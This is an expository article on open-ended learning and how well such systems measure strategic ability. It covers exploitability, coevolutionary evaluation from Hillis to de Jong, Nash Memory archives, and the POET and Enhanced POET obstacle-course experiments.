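# Open-Ended Learning Environments as Tests of Strategic Ability

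## What open-ended learning is and what a test of strategy requires

Open-ended learning is a form of machine learning in which the training system keeps producing new challenges as the learners improve, with no fixed final task. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, and most of it takes place in simulated worlds such as mazes, obstacle courses and team games. Some of these worlds have no rivals, which matters when judging whether a result shows strategic skill, the ability to do well against others who are trying to win.

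### Agents, environments and rewards

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The learning system, or agent, receives an observation from its environment, the world in which it acts. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. The agent has to try moves because nobody labels the good ones, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

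Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the expectation averages over chance in the environment and in the policy. The expectation also includes the behaviour of any second player, who has no separate term in the formula, so the same policy can have a high value against one rival and a low value against another.

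An agent that has attempted one maze a million times may have learned only that maze and nothing about mazes in general. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) counts this overfitting among the major hurdles for reinforcement learning. One common remedy is procedural generation, in which a program makes random choices to create levels, each an instance of the environment with its own walls and monsters. Researchers train the agent on some levels and test it on others it has not seen. They can do the same with co-players, the other policies acting in the environment.

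### Why researchers wanted endless challenges

For a long time, machine learning advanced on tasks that people designed by hand, such as classifying the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of ImageNet, balancing a simulated pole, and playing Atari video games. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, point out that once an algorithm has solved its task or stopped improving on it, running it for longer gains nothing. Samvelyan calls this the "learning wall" and attributes it to the finite supply of challenges. Somebody then has to devise the next task and decide which skills to carry over to it. A benchmark also stops being a useful measure once agents all score near the maximum, because it can no longer distinguish between them.

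The alternative is a program that generates tasks and controls their difficulty. An agent learns little from a level it already solves. It also learns little from a level far beyond its ability, because every attempt fails alike and gives no signal about which changes would help. An ordering of tasks by difficulty is called a curriculum. When the ordering arises without a designer, because other learners in the environment keep changing the task as they improve, researchers call it an autocurriculum. For example, a chess program that trains against a copy of itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

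### What counts as open-ended

The idea of open-ended learning comes from biology. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe evolution on Earth as a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years, whereas the evolutionary algorithms that computer scientists write mostly run for a few days and then converge or get stuck. Stanley and Lehman had tried to address this with novelty search, which selects candidates for differing from earlier ones, regardless of whether they perform better. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, novelty search produced walkers that were on average significantly better than those selected for walking. It still ran out of new behaviors, because there are only so many interesting ways to walk. Stanley, Lehman and Soros conclude that the highest degree of open-endedness requires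 new problems as well as new solutions. In their example, trees were a solution to the problem of survival, and their existence created a new problem, reaching the leaves for food, which giraffes solved.

Wang, Stanley, Jeff Clune and colleagues describe an open-ended algorithm as one that generates challenges and solutions together, in an ever-expanding tree with no common end point.

Open-endedness proved hard to measure from the start. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of "activity statistics", and an artificial world named Geb later passed the test at its highest level. But Stanley and colleagues recount that observers could see little in Geb beyond creatures learning to chase each other. They suspect that judging what counts as an innovation is partly subjective. For example, bicycle gears are an innovation only where there are hills and riders who want to climb them.

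Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the subjective part explicit by defining open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which may be levels, policies or aircraft designs. The observer has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ and predicts a later one, $X_T$; the loss $\ell(t,T)$ records how bad the prediction is. The system is novel if some still later artifact is always harder to predict:

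$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history makes any given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television that shows random noise doesn't stay novel, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

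Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on who observes it and for how long. A series of aircraft designs is open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, but not to a mouse, which cannot learn from it, or to a vastly more knowledgeable alien, which finds nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. For an agent that learned in XLand, a system that generates worlds, games and co-players, they put the horizon at about one month of training because novelty levelled off after that.

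Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the 2024 definition because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything. They instead define, for each level of expected reward $\rho$, a "bit-equivalent", the least information about the environment needed to choose an action with an expected reward of at least $\rho$. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its rewards in proportion to time. A ten-armed slot machine is not open-ended, however random its payouts, because identifying one arm of ten never takes more than about 3.3 bits. The proofs cover only bandits, problems like this one in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value. It is not yet known whether the definition extends to richer worlds, but the objection to the 2024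 definition does not depend on that.

None of these definitions requires an opponent. Hughes and colleagues count both AlphaGo and POET as open-ended. AlphaGo is a Go program that improved by playing against itself, while in POET, obstacle courses evolve alongside simulated walkers that have no rivals. A system can therefore fully meet the 2024 definition without containing any strategy.

### Teaching an agent and measuring one

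A generated challenge can be used to train an agent or to measure its ability, and these uses have different requirements. A challenge is good for training if the agent is better after training on it, and good for measurement if scores on it reliably indicate which agents are better than others.

An environment that teaches well can measure ability poorly, because it fits its challenges to the learner. Suppose a curriculum always supplies levels that the agent solves about half the time. Its score then stays near 50% whether or not the agent improves. Equal scores also don't show that two agents trained this way have equal ability, because they will have met different levels. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, has the same problem, because the agent wins about half its games throughout training. Conversely, a fixed set of very hard levels may rank experts well but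 be useless for teaching a beginner that scores zero whatever it does.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) contrasts open-ended innovation with closed-ended intelligence, in which the task, vocabulary, objective and verifier (whatever checks an answer) are all given in advance. A test needs much of this to be fixed, whereas an open-ended system deliberately leaves it open. Wang and colleagues listed the lack of a universal measure of progress as an obstacle for the whole field, not only for their own algorithm. Their way of recognising a new environment does bring measurement and open-ended learning closer together, because they count an environment as new if it makes new distinctions among agents. In practice, this means that the agents' scores on it rank them in a different order from their scores on existing environments. The ability being compared depends on the environment, so a new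 ranking of walking agents on an obstacle course reflects differences in how well they walk.

### Opponents, best responses and exploitability

An opponent is a co-player whose goals conflict with the agent's. In a two-player zero-sum game, the conflict is total because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest familiar example. In the table below, a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Each entry is the row policy's average result against an opponent who always plays the column's move.

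| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best response to a policy is the strategy that does best against it. Against the player who favours rock, the best response is to play paper every time, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. The average gain from the best response is the policy's exploitability. A player who chooses each of the three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. If both players do this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

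The table also shows why testing agents against a fixed pool of rivals can mislead. If everyone in the pool plays scissors, "always rock" gets a perfect score and the equal mixture scores zero. Ranking them by exploitability reverses the order. A score against fixed rivals therefore depends on the composition of the pool as well as the agent's skill. In a game like this one, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, no single ranking by wins exists.

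Training can follow the same cycle. An agent trained to beat rock will settle on paper, the next version on scissors, and the one after that on rock. Each version beats the one before it, but each has an exploitability of 1. Samvelyan notes that self-play is prone to such cycles, in which an agent forgets how to beat its earlier versions. The kind of observer Hughes and colleagues describe would soon predict this sequence and find nothing novel in it, but in a game with millions of possible strategies, the cycle could be too long for anyone to notice.

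In small games a computer can find the best response to a policy exactly. Murphy describes an experiment on versions of noughts and crosses and of Hex on a three-by-three board in which the players cannot see each other's moves. In earlier comparisons on two-player zero-sum games, PPO, a standard training algorithm, had done worse than a more specialised rival. The experimenters suspected that its settings had been wrong for this kind of game. They corrected the settings and computed the optimal opponent for each trained policy, so that the test measured each policy's worst case. PPO and its close relatives had the lowest exploitability of the methods compared.

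In large games nobody can compute that opponent, so researchers search for a strong one instead. The strongest opponent they find gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. Failing to find one that beats the policy is only weak evidence that the policy is sound, since a better search might have succeeded. For example, TiZero plays simulated football, and its developers wrote that it had mastered the eleven-a-side game. Samvelyan's search for situations in which it plays badly then found significant tactical shortcomings.

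Exploitability and equilibrium give this guarantee only when two players have directly opposed interests. With three or more players, or with partners who must coordinate, an agent can play its part in one equilibrium and still do badly because the others are playing a different one. Open-ended systems generate many worlds of this kind, where a good result with one group of co-players is weaker evidence of how the agent will do with another.

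### Four requirements for a strategic measure

A strategic measure is a score that ranks agents by how well they do against other agents that respond to them, and that stays comparable over time. This definition implies four requirements, and a system may train agents very well without meeting any of them.

The score has to separate strong agents from weak ones, which it can't do if every agent passes or every agent fails. Luck can also hide the difference. Over 100 games, a win rate near one half has a standard error of five percentage points, so an agent that would win 55% of its games in the long run is hard to distinguish from one that would win 50%. Strength also has to be defined independently of the test, or the claim that the test measures it is circular. The definition can come from an exact solution of a small game or from a series of agents with known, increasing amounts of training.

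Scores must be comparable over time and between laboratories. A win rate against the agents currently in training does not meet this requirement, because those agents keep changing. Other groups must be able to run the same levels, rules and rivals, or at least a sample drawn in the same way, and get scores on the same scale.

A test of strategy must contain opponents who respond to the agent. A fixed obstacle does not respond at all. A scripted opponent reacts to moves within a match, but its script stays the same however often the agent exploits it. An opponent that learns between matches can stop the exploit, and one trained specifically against the agent under test comes closest to a best response. Because these differences are large, it is more useful to ask how far a system's opponents respond than whether they do. This requirement seems to conflict with comparability, since changing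 the opponent changes the test. One solution, used in measuring exploitability, is to keep the procedure for finding an opponent constant and let the opponent differ from agent to agent. In a large game, the amount of computing spent on the search must also stay constant, because otherwise a rise in exploitability may only reflect a more thorough search.

Finally, the score has to predict results outside the test. Held-out levels from the same generator check this only weakly, because they share all of the generator's regularities. Samvelyan used a stronger check, testing racing agents trained on generated tracks on copies of Formula 1 circuits. For strategy, a better check is cross-play, meaning matches between agents that trained separately, followed by success in games the test did not include. If an agent's rank in one game carries over to neither other opponents nor other games, the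 agent has shown skill only at that game, which may be all it was trained for.

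## Evolving tests together with the programs that take them

Researchers in evolutionary computation were generating challenges for their programs long before deep reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and breeds the next generation from the better scorers by mixing their parts and adding random changes. The score, called fitness, usually comes from a fixed function. In coevolution, it comes from contests with other individuals that are also evolving, which raises the question of how well it measures ability.

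### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network puts a fixed number of items in order through a fixed sequence of steps. Each step compares the items in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to use as few steps as possible. For sixteen items, the record fell from 65 steps in 1962 to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and 60 in 1969, the last in a network by M. W. Green. A network is easy to check because one that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts any sequence. For sixteen items, there are 65,536 such sequences.

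Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve sorting networks on a parallel computer. The population held 65,536 networks of 60 to 120 steps each. Hillis scored each network by the share of a random sample of sequences that it sorted, and let the better half of the population breed. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network still needed 65 steps. Populations tended to settle on a decent network that no small change improved. The tests also gave little information about which network was better, because almost every surviving network passed most of them after the first few generations.

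Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a group of 10 to 20 test sequences, and it scored a point for each sequence that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. When a flawed network spread through its population, sequences that exposed the flaw spread after it, and networks with the flaw lost their advantage. Populations under fixed scoring had got stuck after a few hundred generations, but those with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands. The best network had 61 steps, one more than Green's.

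Hillis reports the best network from each method and says that the parasites gave consistently better and faster results, but does not show how much the runs varied. The networks also had a head start, since Hillis began them all with 32 steps that most of the best human designs share. Still, 61 is a sound measurement because it does not depend on the parasites. Cartlidge (2004) points out in *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on coevolution, that Hillis ran the best network of each generation on every possible sequence. The parasites' scores only steered the search. Most games cannot be checked this completely, so the evolving opponents have to both steer the search and measure the result.

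### Distinctions and ideal evaluation

Running every solution on every test produces an interaction matrix. In the example below, a 1 means the solution passed the test and a 0 means it failed.

| Test | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C | Share failing | Distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | A over C, B over C |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | A over B, C over B |
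| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Tests passed | 3 | 2 | 2 | | |

A test makes a distinction between two solutions when one gets a better result on it than the other. If $G(a,e)$ is the result of solution $a$ on test $e$, then

$$\text{dist}(e,a,b) \iff G(a,e) > G(b,e)$$

With pass-or-fail results, the number of distinctions a test makes is the number of solutions that pass it times the number that fail. No solution passes test 4, the hardest, and every solution passes test 1, the easiest, so neither makes any distinctions. Hillis's rule for parasites rewards difficulty, so it would give test 4 the top score and fill the next generation with its offspring.

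The totals at the bottom also don't show a difference between B and C. Each passes two tests, but B passes test 2, which C fails, and C passes test 3, which B fails. This is why Liskowski and Krawiec, computer scientists in Poznań, object to averaging results. Solutions often have to master several unrelated skills, and an average treats those skills as one.

In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003), de Jong and Pollack asked how many tests are needed to evaluate solutions without losing information. They suppose that a problem has underlying objectives, which may be unknown. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on all the objectives and better on at least one. An ideal evaluation prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when $a$ dominates $b$. They also require that $a$ is better than $b$ on some objective if and only if $a$ does better than $b$ on some possible test.

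A Complete Evaluation Set is a set of tests that makes every distinction any possible test could make among the given solutions. They prove that comparing solutions by dominance on such a set gives exactly the ideal evaluation. If $a$ dominates $b$ over all possible tests, some possible test favours $a$, so the set contains one that does. No possible test favours $b$, so the set contains none that does. The converse works the same way.

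In the example, tests 2 and 3 form a complete set. On these two tests, A dominates both B and C, and neither B nor C dominates the other. Adding tests 1 and 4 doesn't change these relations. In general, comparing $n$ solutions takes at most $n^2$ tests, one for each ordered pair, however many tests exist. Comparing a hundred chess programs would take at most 10,000 opponents out of an astronomical number of possible ones. POET's rule for deciding whether an obstacle course is new uses a related idea.

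De Jong uses a real game, Nim, as an example in *The challenge of accurate evaluation*. Players take matches from one row at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. With one row of one match and another of three, there are 144 strategies. After dropping duplicate strategies, which get the same results against every opponent, six remain for the first player and nine for the second. Two dimensions built from five of the nine second-player strategies are enough to work out how each of the six first-player strategies does against all nine.

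The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the tests. A set is also complete only for the solutions it was built for, so a new solution may require a new test. De Jong and Pollack's algorithm approximates the set by rewarding tests for the distinctions they make between solutions. They tried it on problems where each solution is a list of numbers and the goal is to raise all of them. In one version, a solution passes a test if it matches or exceeds the test's highest number in the same position, so a population of tests that all peak in one position gives no reward for improving the other numbers. Their algorithm kept making progress on problems where the standard methods they compared it with failed.

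### How well evolving tests agree with the full set

Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution*, chose a problem small enough to check completely to find out how far a score on evolving tests can mislead. In the majority-function problem, each cell in a row holds a zero or a one and repeatedly updates itself based on its neighbours. A solution is an update rule, and it succeeds on a starting row if the cells all settle on whichever value was in the majority at the start. With nine cells there are 512 possible tests, one for each starting row.

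A hundred rules evolved against 64 tests for 200 generations. The baseline was an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that ran every rule on all 512 tests. Yo and de Jong compared four ways of scoring, with ten runs each:

- The average score is the share of tests a rule passes or, for a test, the share of rules that fail it.
- The weighted score gives more credit for passing a test that few rules pass, and for failing a rule that passes most tests.
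- Average informativeness combines the average score, with a weight of 0.7, and the number of distinctions, with a weight of 0.3.
- Weighted informativeness does the same but gives more credit for a distinction that few other tests make.

They judged each method by the true quality of the rules it found, meaning the share of all 512 tests passed, and by the objective fitness correlation, which De Jong introduced in *Objective fitness correlation* (2007). This is the correlation, across the population, between the score that evolution uses and the score on all tests. In the table above, the three solutions score 3, 2 and 2 on all four tests. If the current tests were 1 and 2, the solutions would score 2, 2 and 1, and the correlation would be 0.5. With tests 2 and 3, they would score 2, 1 and 1, and the correlation would be 1. With test 4 alone, every score would be zero and the correlation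 would be undefined.

For the same number of trials, all four coevolving methods found better rules than the baseline, and weighted informativeness did best. It improved as fast per generation as full testing with an eighth as many trials. The correlation started high in every experiment, because the first tests were a random sample of all tests, and fell as the tests evolved. Within a single run it could be negative for some generations, when evolution tended to favour the worse rules.

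The lead of weighted informativeness is less secure than its tiny p-values suggest. Yo and de Jong paired the averages of successive generations, which are not independent, and each average came from only ten runs. On a second problem, evolving programs that detect whether a string contains an odd number of ones, full testing beat all four coevolving methods, though weighted informativeness was still the best of the four. The correlation showed no clear pattern there. The formula also does not fully solve the problem of the impossible test. In the table above, it gives test 4 a score of 0.7 for difficulty alone, while tests 2 and 3 get about 0.53.

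### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

When programs are scored only against opponents that are also evolving, a rise in score may mean that the programs improved, that their opponents got worse, or that both changed at different rates. Cartlidge compares this with school exams in England and Wales, where pass rates at A-level, the exams at the end of secondary school, had risen for 21 years running. It was impossible to tell from the pass rates alone whether students had improved or exams had become easier. Giving a small sample of students the same secret exam each year could settle the question, and some coevolution researchers have used a similar method. One group tested its backgammon programs against a fixed expert program, which works as long as results against that program still distinguish better players from worse ones.

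The rock-paper-scissors cycle described for self-play also occurs between coevolving populations, because each individual gains only from beating its contemporaries. A related failure is forgetting, which Ficici and Pollack (2003) describe in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* as losing a trait that the population will need again later. Once no current opponent exploits a weakness, mutations can bring it back without reducing fitness.

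One way to detect cycles is to play the best individual of each generation against the best of every earlier generation. In a plot of the results, steady progress appears as a smooth trend and cycling appears as bands of wins and losses, although Cartlidge found that these plots can be ambiguous.

Disengagement occurs when one side becomes so strong that everyone on the other side gets the same score. Suppose the tests have a natural advantage. The few tests that some solutions can pass are the only ones that separate good solutions from bad, but they score lower than the unbeatable tests and leave fewer offspring. Eventually every solution fails every test, selection has no differences in score to act on, and both populations drift at random. This is what happens when test 4 takes over the population. One remedy is to stop rewarding tests for winning every time. *Learning lessons from the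 common cold* (2002) applied this approach to sorting networks and reported results suggesting that it can help on practical problems.

A balanced score can also mislead. Cartlidge describes one population that generates coin tosses and another that guesses them. A guesser's best play is to choose at random, which wins half the time. But if half the guessers always say heads and the others always say tails, they too win half the time on average, as long as the tosses are balanced. Their average result is the same as at the Nash equilibrium, although each guesser would lose every round to an opponent that noticed its habit.

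### Archives and the limits of their guarantees

An obvious way to prevent forgetting is to keep old opponents. The Hall of Fame, a method from the 1990s, stores the best individual of each generation and tests newcomers against both a sample of this archive and their current rivals. As the archive outgrows the current population, beating current rivals matters less. The method eventually behaves like ordinary evolution against a fixed set of tests, and the population can get stuck again. Researchers who now use language models to write the competing programs also have to decide which old opponents to keep. *Coevolution, Memory and Balance* proposes adjusting how fast each population evolves based on how well it is doing, which keeps the populations diverse and reduces the need for a long memory.

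Ficici and Pollack's Nash Memory stores an archive of strategies and a mixture, the probabilities of playing each one. In rock-paper-scissors, an archive that contains only rock must always play rock, which has an exploitability of 1. When the search finds paper, the best mixture is to always play paper, and the exploitability is still 1. Once it finds scissors, the mixture can play each move a third of the time, and the exploitability drops to zero. Ficici and Pollack claim that the stored mixture approaches the quality of a Nash equilibrium without slipping back.

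The original guarantee covered only symmetric games, in which both sides choose from the same strategies, so it did not apply to Hillis's networks and test sequences. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games whose sides have different strategies. De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* uses dominance instead of equilibrium. Its archive accepts any improvement that the tests can detect, whereas some earlier archives had entry conditions so strict that progress could stall.

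All these guarantees depend on the search, because an archive improves only if the search supplies it with sufficiently varied candidates. Yo and de Jong note that nobody had proved how quickly the archive would improve, so reaching a given accuracy might take an infeasible amount of time. The Nash Memory also sets no limit on the size of its archive. Manning (2010), in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function*, saw this as a possible obstacle in large games and tried a version with limited resources on Othello.

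*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* later applied the Parallel Nash Memory to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce, say, realistic images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The paper reports solutions that are less exploitable than those of standard training. It also proves steady convergence to a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, in which neither side can find an improvement with the computing power it has.

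## POET: obstacle courses that evolve with the walkers

POET evolves tests alongside the programs that take them, as Hillis did, but it discards tests that are far too hard. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used it to generate obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, pairing each course with a walker that trains on it.

POET takes its rule for discarding tests from minimal criterion coevolution, a 2017 algorithm by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley that evolved mazes together with neural networks. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The mazes grew more complex under this rule, but the algorithm didn't push networks to improve on mazes they had already solved. It also immediately discarded any maze slightly too hard for every current network, even if one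 of them could have learned it with a little practice. POET instead trains a walker on every course and accepts courses on which a walker makes only partial progress.

### The walkers and their courses

The walker is a two-dimensional robot from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning environments. It has 2,000 time steps to cross a course from left to right. Its neural network receives 24 numbers, ten of them from range sensors that detect the terrain, and outputs four, one for each hip and knee. At each time step the reward is

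$$r = 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\theta - 0.00035\,\tau$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance moved forward, $\Delta\theta$ the change in the angle of the body and $\tau$ the torque from the motors. A fall gives −100 instead and ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with a total of at least 230, which in their observation takes reasonably efficient walking.

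Each course has settings for the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A random seed determines the exact layout. POET stores the seed with the settings, so it can rebuild the same course later.

### The loop

A run starts with flat ground and a walker whose network has random weights. POET then repeats five operations, with training in every iteration and the other four at intervals.

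1. POET chooses parents from the courses whose own walkers score at least 200. It makes up to 512 children by changing the parents' obstacle settings a little and drawing new seeds. A gap width, for example, changes by 0.4 at a time.
2. Each child inherits a copy of its parent's walker. POET keeps the child only if this walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. This band is the minimal criterion, and it removes courses that are too hard or too easy to learn from.
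3. POET ranks the remaining children by novelty, the average distance between a child's settings and those of the five most similar courses in the run so far. It tries all the current walkers on the most novel children, gives each child the best walker, and admits it if the score is still within the band.
4. Every walker trains on its own course. POET tries 512 randomly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts its weights towards the copies that scored well. This method is called evolution strategies.
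5. POET tries walkers from the other courses on each course, both unchanged and after one training step there. If the best of them beats the resident walker, a copy replaces it.

Once there are more than 20 courses, POET retires the oldest with their walkers.

Wang and colleagues give two accounts of how POET chooses among children that pass the minimal criterion. In their supplement, POET ranks them by novelty, as above, which favours variety. In their description of the experiments, it admits the lowest-scoring children first, which favours courses that the walkers find hard. Under either rule, the lower limit of 50 keeps out courses on which the inherited walker fails completely.

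Transfers between courses can help in ways that are hard to plan. In one run, a walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET made a new version of that course with small stumps, where a copy of the crouching walker stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. Given 3,000 iterations, the upright gait scored 349 and the crouching gait 309.

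Across three runs, POET tried to replace a resident walker with one from another course about 19,000 times per run, and about half of these attempts succeeded. To test whether these transfers were essential, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without them. They graded courses by three thresholds: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the "Hardcore" version of the Gym environment. A course that meets one threshold is "challenging", two "very challenging" and all three "extremely challenging". Without transfer, POET solved no extremely challenging courses.

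### Courses that direct training could not solve

To test whether POET was needed to solve its courses, Wang and colleagues took three that it had solved and trained new walkers on each from scratch. They used the same evolution strategies, with five attempts per course and up to 16,000 training steps per attempt. The best attempt on each course scored 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, while POET's walkers had scored at least 230 on all three. The walkers trained from scratch learned to move forward and then stop in front of an obstacle, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling.

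This comparison favours POET because the test courses were ones it had already solved. Direct training had to solve those specific courses, while POET could drop unproductive ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some after-the-fact analysis is unavoidable when an algorithm has no target set in advance. The result still shows that these courses are very hard to learn from scratch by direct training, and that walkers can learn them by training on other courses first.

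A stronger control used a curriculum that started the walker on flat ground and moved the obstacles step by step towards the settings of a target course, advancing whenever the walker scored 200. Each control run had as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors. The control often solved the challenging targets but failed to match POET on the very challenging and extremely challenging ones. One possible reason is that a direct curriculum leaves out useful detours. The crouching walker, for instance, learned to walk better on flat ground by first training among stumps, which a curriculum for flat ground would not include.

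### Enhanced POET and the order of the walkers

The original courses could vary in only a few ways, so POET would eventually run out of new ones. In 2020 Wang and colleagues replaced the list of settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The first networks are simple and produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations add nodes and connections, which makes the landscapes more intricate. In theory such a network can produce any landscape.

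But POET had measured novelty by comparing settings, and these networks have no fixed list of settings to compare. Wang and colleagues instead measured how differently two courses rank the walkers, building on de Jong and Pollack's distinctions. The measure is called PATA-EC, short for "performance of all transferred agents environment characterization". POET first runs every current and archived walker on the course and records the scores. It then clips the scores to a fixed range, since differences among hopeless walkers, or among walkers that have already mastered the course, matter little for learning. Finally it replaces the scores with ranks, spread evenly from −0.5 for the worst walker to 0.5 for the best. If $r_i(E)$ is the rank of walker $i$ on course $E$, the distance between two courses is

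$$d(E,E') = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(r_i(E) - r_i(E')\big)^2}$$

The table below gives an invented example with five walkers and a range of 50 to 300. Each cell shows the raw score followed by the rank value.

| Walker | Flat ground | Gentle slope | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 → 0.5 | 260 → 0.5 | 170 → 0.25 |
| B | 280 → 0.25 | 230 → 0.25 | 130 → 0 |
| C | 240 → 0 | 180 → 0 | 90 → −0.25 |
| D | 190 → −0.25 | 140 → −0.25 | 20 → −0.5 |
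| E | 120 → −0.5 | 70 → −0.5 | 240 → 0.5 |

Clipping changes 310 to 300 and 20 to 50, which does not affect the order here. Walker E keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground, where E comes last, but helps it step over stumps, where it comes first. The distance between flat ground and stumps is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.12. Every walker scores lower on the slope than on flat ground, but the order is the same, so the distance between these two courses is zero. Extra difficulty alone therefore doesn't make a course new, unlike under Hillis's rule for parasites. The novelty of a course is again its average distance to the five nearest courses.

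Ranking the walkers discards the size of the differences between their scores. Two walkers that score 200 and 201 and then swap places affect the distance as much as two that score 100 and 200 and swap, so a trivial difference can make a course look new. PATA-EC also needed 82.4% more training steps than the hand-made measure to reach the same diversity and difficulty on the original type of course. But unlike the hand-made measure, it requires no knowledge of stumps or gaps and can be used wherever agents get scores.

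Wang and colleagues also made transfer stricter. An incoming walker had to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after a training step on the course. The share of transfer attempts that succeeded fell from about 50% to 22%, which suggests that many earlier replacements had been due to lucky scores. In a separate experiment on the original courses, the stricter rule achieved the same results with about 80% of the training steps.

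### Counting new courses with ANNECS

To measure whether a run keeps producing new challenges, Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it passes the minimal criterion against all the walkers the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and some walker eventually solves it. These conditions exclude courses that earlier walkers find easy and courses that no walker can solve.

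The runs lasted 60,000 iterations with 40 active courses, and each took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The original POET kept up with the enhanced version at first, but its count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count kept rising to the end, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000 iterations because harder courses took longer to train on. Wang and colleagues expect it to level off eventually too, since the walker can physically cross only so many kinds of terrain.

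Enhanced POET attributes the original POET's plateau to its limited set of obstacles. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the two versions also differed in how they measured novelty and transferred walkers. Running the new landscapes with the old transfer rule, for example, would have helped separate the effects.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with direct training more systematically. From each of five runs they took one course solved early, one from the middle and one from the end, choosing the course with the lowest initial score at each stage. They trained new walkers on these 15 courses with evolution strategies and with PPO, the standard algorithm that did well in the small board games Murphy describes. They tried each method directly and with a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to full height in steps of 2%. Five attempts at each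 combination made 300 training runs, each with as much computation as POET had used on the course and its ancestors. The new walkers could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on middle and late ones, and direct training solved none of the late ones. As before, the comparison included only courses that POET had solved, but adding a second algorithm makes it less likely that the gap came from a weakness of evolution strategies.

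### What the scores can measure

ANNECS measures how productive a run is, so two runs could have the same count even if the walkers in one were much better. A walker's score on its own course is not much better for telling strong agents from weak ones, because every course that POET has solved has a walker scoring 230 or more.

Wang and colleagues provide a better basis for comparison by testing the walkers from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80 courses. Each walker solved its own course. Most did poorly on courses created much later, as one might expect, but they also had limited success on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that POET produces specialists and no generalists that can solve most of the courses. The results show which walker suits which course, but they give little reason to call any one walker the best.

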